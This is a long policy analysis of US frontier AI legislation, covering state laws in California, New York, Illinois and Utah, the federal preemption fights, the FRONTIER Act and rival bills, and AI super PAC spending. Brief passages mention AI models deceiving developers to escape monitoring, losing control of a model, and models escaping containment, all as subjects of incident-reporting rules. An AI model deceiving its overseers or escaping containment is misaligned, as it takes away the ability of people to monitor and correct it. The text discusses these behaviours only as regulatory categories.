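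The legislature made these cuts before the final bill reached Newsom, so it is hard to know which of them his office wanted. Governor Hochul's role in New York is clear. The version that legislators passed there in June 2025 still resembled SB 1047. It prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the text published by the New York State Senate required developers to explain how their tests accounted for misuse and modification by others. Hochul's agreement with legislators replaced much of this with California's language. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews describes the result as a collision between pressure from the technology industry and sponsors who wanted stronger guardrails.

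New York's amendments to the RAISE Act removed the ban on risky releases and the threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which had applied to developers regardless of revenue. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and gained a new office in the state's financial regulator, funded by the large developers.

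Illinois then restored the audit that California had dropped. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or being paid based on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor's main job is to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own plan, and to assess its internal controls. The auditor is not required to judge whether the plan is good enough.

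### Who changed sides

Anthropic, which had only cautiously accepted the final SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. It praised the new bill for relying on disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates", so the bill had changed more than the company's position had.

OpenAI's position changed more. It opposed SB 1047, and later asked Newsom to treat its signature of a voluntary European code as compliance with California's rules, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. In April 2026 it backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3444. According to Fortune (2026), the bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability even when their models caused the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. To qualify, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, a condition it could meet by accepting the European requirements or making an agreement with a federal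 agency. Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

By the end of May, OpenAI was supporting SB 315. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the three nearly identical laws as the basis of a national standard built by the states, which it called "reverse federalism". The change looks less dramatic because a company that already complies in California loses little if Illinois copies most of California's law, and it gains some protection against a state passing a stricter one. Still, SB 315 included compulsory audits and no liability shield, so OpenAI accepted stricter terms than it had asked for in April.

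Much of the organised technology industry still objected to SB 53. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. In a joint letter, they complained that the bill exempted small developers even though these could also build dangerous models, and gave DeepSeek as the example. In 2024, by contrast, opponents of SB 1047 had spent months warning that it would harm small start-ups.

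The letter still had a point. Newsom's advisers had cautioned against thresholds based on the size of the developer, and his veto message had objected to a law that covered only the largest models. SB 53 kept the computing threshold he had criticised and added a revenue test, so its milder duties are a more likely reason that he signed it after vetoing SB 1047. Legislators' support had barely changed. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records the final Senate vote as 29 to 8, almost the same as the vote on SB 1047.

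### Where open-weight developers stand now

The federal government has favoured open weights under both Biden and Trump. In July 2024, Biden's Commerce Department advised against restricting them for the time being and proposed monitoring the risks. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and called for encouraging open models, while leaving each developer to decide whether to publish. It argued that open models free start-ups from depending on a closed supplier, and that American ones could become a global standard.

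That last argument gained force in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model nearly as good as the best American ones. Since then, supporters of open weights have talked less about students and small start-ups and more about China. They say the world will build on Chinese models if American companies don't release open models of their own.

This is a good argument for having strong American open models, but not for letting any particular one skip a safety assessment, which is all the state laws require of the largest developers. Those laws also apply in principle to Chinese developers, and New York's covers any frontier model operating even partly in the state. But a fine would have little effect on a company with no American assets.

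None of the developers and organisations most associated with open models is among SB 53's registered opponents. Hugging Face and Mozilla had both criticised SB 1047, and their general position has not changed much. Mozilla organised a public statement in 2023 arguing that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can examine it, and Hugging Face urged the White House in March 2025 to put open development at the centre of its AI plan. The most likely reason they did not register opposition to SB 53 is that it required almost nothing of the developers they represent.

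Meta's absence is weaker evidence because the company belongs to CCIA, but it called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it. Zuckerberg had written that summer that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. A year later, Meta signed the industry letter against restrictions on open weights. The two positions are consistent if Meta wants to decide for itself what to open-source.

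The 2026 bills differ in how much they would change that choice. SB 315 treats a downloadable model like any other. The federal "kill switch" bill might rule out releasing the most powerful models for download. SB 3444 would have helped open-weight frontier developers most, because they have the most to fear from liability.

### Europe's open-source exemption

Unlike any American frontier law, the European Union's AI Act explicitly exempts open models from some requirements. Since August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the European market have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, don't have to keep the documentation or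 inform other businesses, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training data summary.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and regulators may also consider other evidence, such as the model's capabilities or number of users. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack, whether or not they publish the weights. The exemption also requires an open licence. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that restricts companies with very large numbers of users does not qualify, and Meta's Llama licences have contained such a restriction.

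In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models themselves and proposing codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had lobbied for this position, and Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. The final act still contains binding rules for the models. But the pressure probably helped to secure an open-source exemption for them, since the European Parliament's earlier draft had specifically excluded foundation models from its own exemption.

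Mistral's next moves showed that a company's interests may be only loosely tied to the cause it invokes. In February 2024, a few weeks after EU governments approved the AI Act's text, it released its best model without publishing the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled. In July 2025, Mistral joined other European companies in asking for a delay to the act. That same month it agreed to sign the voluntary code that helps developers comply, while Meta refused.

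Europe exempts developers of open models, except when the models are among the most powerful. American states exempt small developers, regardless of whether they are open. A university laboratory has little to do under either system. A large open-weight developer has duties under both, but Europe's are heavier because they require the developer to reduce the risks it finds.

### Utah

Democrats control the government in California, New York and Illinois, so Utah is the best available test of whether only Democrats support frontier laws. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, proposed a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. The bill also required plans for protecting children, a subject that Trump's December 2025 order had left to the states.

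In February the White House wrote in a short memo to Utah's Senate leadership that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Fiefia later withdrew the bill.

Fiefia, a Republican in one of the most Republican states, sponsored compulsory rules, which suggests that Republican beliefs about government were not the main obstacle. Those beliefs seem to have affected the design of the rules more than their aim. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah lawmakers are now considering compulsory audits, and that they are worried about conflicts of interest and how to require audits without expanding government. Fiefia also does not fit the idea that legislators take their opinions from party leaders, since he said in December that he would bring the bill back in the coming session despite clear opposition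 from the White House.

The remaining explanation is pressure from the top of the party, which can stop a bill without changing anyone's mind. The timing supports this explanation but does not prove it, since many bills fail in Utah's 45-day session without pressure from Washington. The session that begins in January 2027 will be a better test, because the president is the same and the bill will be similar. The White House's position may be harder to defend this time, since Trump accepted outside auditors in the September accord. Passage would show that presidential opposition was never enough on its own to stop a Republican state, but the reason for another failure may be as hard to identify as before.

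Fiefia thinks Congress should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states. But he doubts that Congress will pass a comprehensive law within a year.

### What a count of state laws can show

New York University's Center on Technology Policy counts all state AI laws, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025. Among states where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers, 61% of the Republican states and 69% of the Democratic states had passed at least one AI law in 2026, a gap that two more Republican states would have closed.

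The count does not show whether Trump's December order caused the fall from 39 states to 29. Ten of the 21 states without a new law were still in session, and some states may have already done what they wanted in 2025. The order put federal broadband funding at risk, but the states with the most to lose did not clearly hold back. States that had passed laws were due an average of $742 million, compared with $921 million for those that had not, though counting California alone among the states with laws would give that group the higher average.

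Eight Republican-controlled states and six Democratic ones passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of the year, so it is hard to argue that Republican states as a group obeyed the White House and stopped regulating AI. Federal pressure may instead have influenced which subjects states chose to regulate. The order had exempted child safety and data centres, and states were active on both, while broad laws against discrimination by algorithms almost disappeared and Colorado cut back its own. Babwah Brennen points out that children and data centres would probably have attracted attention anyway.

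A count of enacted laws also leaves out bills that failed under pressure. A Republican state that passed a chatbot law but dropped a frontier-model bill would count as having regulated AI, just as Illinois would. So far, all three frontier-model laws have passed in states that Democrats control.

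## Why has federal preemption divided every camp?

Congress could override all three frontier laws with one of its own and bar other states from passing similar ones. Few people in the debate object to having a federal law on frontier models, but they disagree about what Congress should have to provide in exchange for the states' powers. Republicans, Democrats and safety advocates have all disagreed among themselves on that question.

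### One rule or fifty

Industry groups' main argument for preemption is cost. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

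At a debate in December 2026, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, complained that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. Keith reports that he warned small businesses might leave states where compliance becomes too difficult.

That is a fair argument about laws on chatbots or privacy, but it has little to do with the frontier laws, whose main duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For frontier models, the better argument is that a dangerous model can harm people in every state, and that no state government is equipped to supervise their developers.

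Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Congress should act where state AI laws fall short. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but its law gives no agency explicit power to write those standards. Since developers pay their own auditors, he expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors and set minimum requirements for their work. Bullock also points to xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a cursory safety plan, because the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

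Opponents of preemption point first to Congress, which has passed no laws on frontier AI. States pass laws far more easily, as Bullock accepts, so a federal law that overrode theirs could lock in the rules of 2026 while the models kept improving. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, about one proposal for temporary preemption. Federal rules also depend on the people enforcing them, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

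States also give Congress laws to copy. The first serious federal proposal took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's SB 53. Had Congress passed a moratorium in the summer of 2025, it would have stopped SB 53 before Newsom could sign it.

### The moratorium and its defeat

On 14 May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws as part of the Republicans' budget bill. Civil rights and consumer groups objected in a letter that states were already protecting people from harmful uses of AI in hiring, housing and health care (NCLC, 2025). The House passed the bill by a single vote on 22 May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill if she had.

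Opponents disagreed about how much the moratorium would block. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a briefing against it on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, warned that it would block even lawsuits for fraud and wrongful death. Bullock reads it more narrowly, as covering only laws that single out AI. Both agree that it offered essentially nothing to replace the state laws it would block.

The Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions without a real effect on spending or revenue out of budget bills, so Republicans on the Commerce Committee turned the moratorium into a condition on funding. As Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains, states that wanted money from BEAD, a federal broadband programme, would have to comply with the moratorium. This might satisfy the Byrd rule, but a rural state could lose broadband money because it had a law on deepfakes.

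Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was a particular problem for the moratorium's supporters, because her state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. At the end of June she and Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's names and likenesses. But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics said companies would use this clause against the laws the exemptions were supposed to protect. Blackburn abandoned the compromise within about a day.

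On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates senators' opposition to preemption, since even Cruz voted for removal. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters had nothing to gain by voting for an unpopular provision that was going to lose. But the vote does show that Republican leaders could not assemble a majority for preemption without federal rules, even in a bill that needed no Democratic votes.

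### Preemption without a law

Trump revived the idea in November 2025. The free-market legal group WLF (2026) quotes his declaration that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill but gave up in early December after opposition from both parties. The bill Congress passed included rules on the military's own use of AI but did not preempt state laws.

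On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the BEAD broadband money. An earlier attempt to tie broadband money to state AI laws had failed in the Senate, but the order did so without a vote.

A president can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has objected on these grounds to each of the administration's moves, including a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before any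 court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The administration got a weaker law without having to win its legal argument, though Colorado's legislators had already postponed the old law once, so the lawsuits may only have sped up its replacement.

It did less to reduce the number of proposals. AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) counts more than 1,000 in state legislatures that spring, although federal resistance had stalled bills in Republican-controlled Louisiana and Missouri.

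The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. It would preempt "too burdensome" state laws but let states keep some rules protecting children and copyrighted material. Similar concerns had ended the deal with Blackburn. Schruers welcomed the framework, while EPIC called it "light on protection". The framework still offered safety advocates no binding rules for frontier developers, which gave Democrats little reason to negotiate.

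### The June bargain

The first offer of that kind came from the House. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft, with two more members from each party. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which Trahan had called "morally bankrupt". Bullock reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and that Trahan joined him because of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to software.

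The draft would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, as the state laws do. It would also have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal body that tests AI models, and made it responsible for licensing independent auditors. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States would have kept their general laws, such as those on privacy and civil rights, and their power to regulate what happens after a model's release.

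Trahan defended the trade in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard," she said. She argued that a single rule made sense for building models, while states would still regulate the products people use. She said the three-year limit would force Congress to revisit the subject, which it never had to do with Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what users post.

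She also said that the draft made the toughest state laws national, which was partly true. The think tank FPF found that a company would have to report a safety incident even if nobody had been harmed, which is stricter than the state laws. But FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

The word "development" posed a harder problem. A state law that forbids chatbots to encourage suicide applies to a released product, so on Trahan's reading it would survive. But if a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court might decide that the state was regulating development. Bullock thinks courts would consider a law's effect in this way. He cites a case in which California banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs, and the Supreme Court held that the ban was in effect an order to slaughterhouses,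 which only the federal government could regulate.

On this reading, the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It would also have put many states' child-safety rules for chatbots in doubt. Trahan's office accepted that the draft would reach beyond the three frontier laws. Saxena reports that the office named a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on labelling AI-generated content.

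Bullock concluded that the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that Congress should not pass it as written. He wanted the preemption limited to the subjects the federal rules would cover. He predicted that most safety advocates would then support the bill or at least stop opposing it.

### The advertisements against Trahan

Some of the draft's opponents objected to any preemption, however it was worded. Two weeks before the draft's release, a coalition that had spent a year fighting preemption urged Trahan to reject "any deal that would preempt state AI laws" in a letter published by Tech Oversight (2026).

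Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, began advertising in Representative Trahan's Massachusetts district the week the draft appeared. ARI and its allies had also gathered more than 4,000 petition signatures, according to MacKenzie in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*. One advertisement showed footage of the 1960s civil rights movement, then claimed that "AI oligarchs" wanted to roll back civil rights and that Trahan was taking their side. The other played "Amazing Grace" over headlines about chatbots, suicide and a school shooting.

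MASSterList's *Keller on states' rights and a bizarre AI battle* reports that the two ads cost six figures, and calls them character assassination. It points out that Trahan was an ideological ally with only token opposition for re-election. ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, was more careful in a newspaper article. He acknowledged that the draft would preserve general laws and many state rules on released products, but did not think this was enough.

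The advertisements were misleading because the draft expressly preserved civil rights law, which Trahan had negotiated to keep. But they had some basis, since Bullock's analysis suggests that courts might have struck down some state laws protecting children from chatbots. The advertisements also left out the bill's rules for frontier developers, which were the strictest that Congress had yet seen.

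ARI argued in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* that state lawmakers had acted as a backstop while Congress stalled, and that restricting them would be "a generational mistake". On 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states, including Republicans, signed a letter opposing the draft. State Senator Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort with an Ohio Republican and in collaboration with ARI, according to his office's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*. Fiefia also signed, and a week later he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

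In Washington, the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the preemption. So did a commission of House Democrats led by Ted Lieu and two colleagues, which said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock found this complaint strange because no other serious federal bill came closer to doing so.

Republican leaders were not enthusiastic either. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, supported preemption but planned to rely on a committee chairman, rather than Obernolte, for a bill. The draft, a compromise between two members of Congress, had the backing of two large software and technology trade groups but had won over neither party.

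### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Obernolte then split their draft into 11 bills so each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* remarks that seven weeks from discussion draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject.

The new bill's preemption was much narrower. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas of catastrophic risk regulation: disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. It expressly preserved state rules protecting children from AI systems. It also left out liability, so a state could arguably still pass something like SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, although it could not require developers to get a certificate before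 releasing a model.

Opponents had won most of what Bullock had asked for, but Section 9 had no expiry date. The July bill would have stopped states from doing fewer things than the June draft, but indefinitely rather than for three years. The word "new" was also unclear. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a favourable analysis, describes the bill as overriding new state laws, whereas Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, reads it as also overriding the three existing ones.

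The bill's federal rules were stronger than any state's. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed auditor to judge whether its precautions were adequate. Illinois does not require that judgment. The test was whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Developers would have to report stolen weights even if the theft hurt nobody. They would also have to report any loss of control over a model, including during tests, so the bill would probably have covered the intrusion into Hugging Face.

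Under the federal bill, the commerce secretary could order a developer to stop developing or using a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, the order would also apply to later models trained in substantial part on the first model's weights or outputs. Open-weight developers had already fought over responsibility for derivative models in California, and the bill raised the issue again. No order could retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

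The bill also protected companies from the government. Officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. That would have prevented the administration from improvising such a restriction from its export-control powers, as it seemed to have done with Anthropic's models in June.

ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the improvement but objected to the preemption and the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. Trahan's office published praise from nine organisations, not including CCIA.

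Part of the bill supports the critics who feared slow revision. Officials would have to review the requirements for safety plans every year, but they could raise, and not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. If a cheaper training method produced a dangerous model below those thresholds, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it, and states could not fill the gap with their own audit or disclosure rules.

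In September a group of senators offered more federal regulation in exchange for preemption. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The senators did not introduce it before the election.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had also been writing a bill and circulating it to lawmakers. Politico published the leaked draft on 16 October. Hashim (2026) compared it with the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* and showed that it had a similar outline but gave the government much less power.

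| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Commerce Department licenses them and can revoke a licence | Auditors certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | Commerce issues an order, which the company can then challenge | Commerce must first persuade a federal court |
| Role of the court | Sets aside a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides every question without deferring to Commerce or the auditors |
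| State laws | No new duties on disclosure, audits or incident reporting | Similar, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
| Later changes | Commerce sets and updates minimum requirements | Commerce cannot set standards for auditors or for a safe model |

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". The draft directed the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm that might follow from leaving the model available. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make such an order harder to get than it is under existing law. Bullock repeated his warning about auditors competing to be the least bothersome. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said a law preempting state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change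 over time.

Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that carry out AI research. He and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both attribute the rest of the draft to how Anthropic was treated that year. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than worried about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone.

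Anthropic had some reason to fear arbitrary officials. The export controls on its models lasted 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company ordinarily could not go to court until the commerce secretary had issued a final order, so a provisional order of the same length could end before a judge looked at it. That is a good argument for quick judicial review of provisional orders, but it does not justify letting auditors certify themselves. Self-certification is unrelated to arbitrary officials and would make audits easier for every developer to pass.

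Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

### The December bills

The midterm elections changed what Democrats were willing to offer. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would make federal rules a floor, leaving stronger state laws in place. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, was drafting an auditing bill that would also set a floor. He had never opposed preemption in principle, but according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), he would now reject any bill that made federal standards a ceiling.

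Two stronger proposals followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy, who is from Utah like Fiefia, is the only Republican formally behind any of the three proposals. Hashim and colleagues write that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override a stronger state law, which they call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

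| | Who evaluates models | Main power over developers | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Licensed auditors | Disclosure and audits | No laws on development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed auditors | Emergency orders | No new duties in three areas |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Stronger ones survive |
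| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval needed before release | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | Binding safety standards, liability and limits on the pace of development | Stronger ones survive |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest draft. Under it, CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. They say the draft's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

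A floor can be hard to apply. A state might require incident reports sooner than the federal law does but from fewer companies, and somebody would have to decide whether the state law was stronger overall. A floor also gives industry much less than a ceiling does, because a company could still face additional rules in fifty states. Obernolte was still talking to Trahan in early December but had not joined her revised bill.

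### Did refusing the June deal pay off?

The July bill is the best evidence that criticism changed the draft. Within seven weeks of the draft's release, Trahan and Obernolte had narrowed its preemption from almost any law on developing AI to laws on three subjects, and had protected child-safety laws by name. They did this months before Democrats won Congress. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion only two days before Trahan and Obernolte introduced the bill, too late to explain much of the change. Criticism is the most likely cause, but the bill doesn't show whether ARI's advertisements had more effect than the letters, the state legislators or Bullock's legal arguments.

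The move to a federal floor in November is weaker evidence. By then Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development, Democrats had won both chambers, and Trahan no longer needed Obernolte to pass a bill in the House. She might have asked for a federal floor in 2027 even if every safety group had welcomed her June draft.

Refusal also had a downside, at least in theory. Bullock wanted Congress to start building a competent federal regulator immediately, because an agency cannot develop expertise in the middle of a crisis. If the June draft had become law by the end of 2026, CAISI could have started writing rules for auditors in 2027. If Congress instead passes the SAFE AI Act next summer, most of its measures will not apply until around the beginning of 2029. The June draft's preemption would have expired in December 2029.

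But the June draft was unlikely to become law in 2026. Scalise wanted a different bill, Lieu's commission would not negotiate over this one, and it would have needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Eleven of the package's less controversial bills cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Safety groups probably gave up a small chance of an early law in exchange for a better position in the next Congress.

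Whether that position succeeds depends on Republicans, who accepted federal safety rules in June partly because they were getting preemption. The December proposals offer them almost none. If at least four Republican senators vote for a bill with a federal floor and Trump signs it, refusing the deal will have worked. If the bills stall over preemption while the president keeps making decisions about individual models, critics of ARI's campaign will have a stronger case.

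The states will provide some evidence sooner. The June draft would have blocked a broad class of state laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029. If legislatures pass few such laws, or only copies of California's, safety groups will have defended a power that the states hardly used. A stricter law from Illinois or New York, or Fiefia's bill in Utah, would count in favour of their decision to defend it.

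## Does AI money change elections and laws?

The members of Congress who will vote on those bills from January won their seats in the first American election with large AI super PACs. On polling day, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) put AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, with $50.2 million of it helping Democrats. That is a lot for a single issue, though Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the election.

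### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, took its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Andreessen's firm was among Fairshake's biggest donors. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, used to be Fairshake's spokesman, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

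*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the group's strategy as building a very large fund, spending heavily against a few candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and supporting many allies or potential allies in both parties. The fund is useful even unspent, because politicians can look up how much the group could spend against them. A well-publicised defeat makes that threat believable. Supporting many likely winners gives the group allies in office and a high success rate to advertise.

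In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of crypto, and $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, the first-round vote that decides who reaches the general election. Both lost, and Fortune (2025) reports that Leading the Future hoped to repeat that success. But the spending in California benefited Adam Schiff, who has since introduced the MONITOR Act, a bill Andreessen's firm is very unlikely to have wanted.

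Brown ran again in 2026 and won, even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that Fairshake's power depended on lawmakers' fear, and that they now have less to be afraid of. Brown's victory also makes his earlier defeat look like weaker evidence that money changes elections. The national mood could explain both results, since he lost in a Republican state when Trump was winning the presidency and won there when Democrats were winning almost everywhere.

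### Two networks and a smaller rival

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants Congress to preempt state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. The network has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission. Its non-profit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that the non-profit had about $50 million in August and was starting a campaign in favour of data centres.

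The network's separate arms let it tailor its messages to each party's voters. In Texas, American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a lawyer who had worked for Musk's super PAC, as a "MAGA warrior" (The Texas Tribune (2026)). In New York, Think Big attacked a Democrat over his former employer's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations. The employer was the data company Palantir, and NBC News points out that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale supports Leading the Future.

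Many of the advertisements on both sides do not mention AI. One, described in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for standing up to drug companies. A candidate who wins with this kind of help knows who paid for it, but the voters have not expressed a view about AI.

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, who also leads ARI, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Their network has a similar structure, with Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and a non-profit, Public First Action. According to Scripps News, Public First Action has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic barred the use of its donations for election work, so the super PACs depend on other donors. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million.

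Guardrails Alliance, a much smaller group, launched in June 2026 with $5 million from tech workers, unions and parents (The Next Web, *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest*, 2026). It spent mostly against candidates, including two Republicans whom Leading the Future supported, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Both lost. Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, also lost, to an opponent whom the group supported with $300,000 (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). The national swing against Republicans cannot explain his defeat, but it is only one race.

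### New York's 12th district

The networks' most expensive race was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Jerry Nadler was retiring from a safely Democratic seat, so the primary's winner was almost certain to go to Congress. One candidate was Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. He was Leading the Future's first target and, by the time of the primary, still the only candidate it had opposed.

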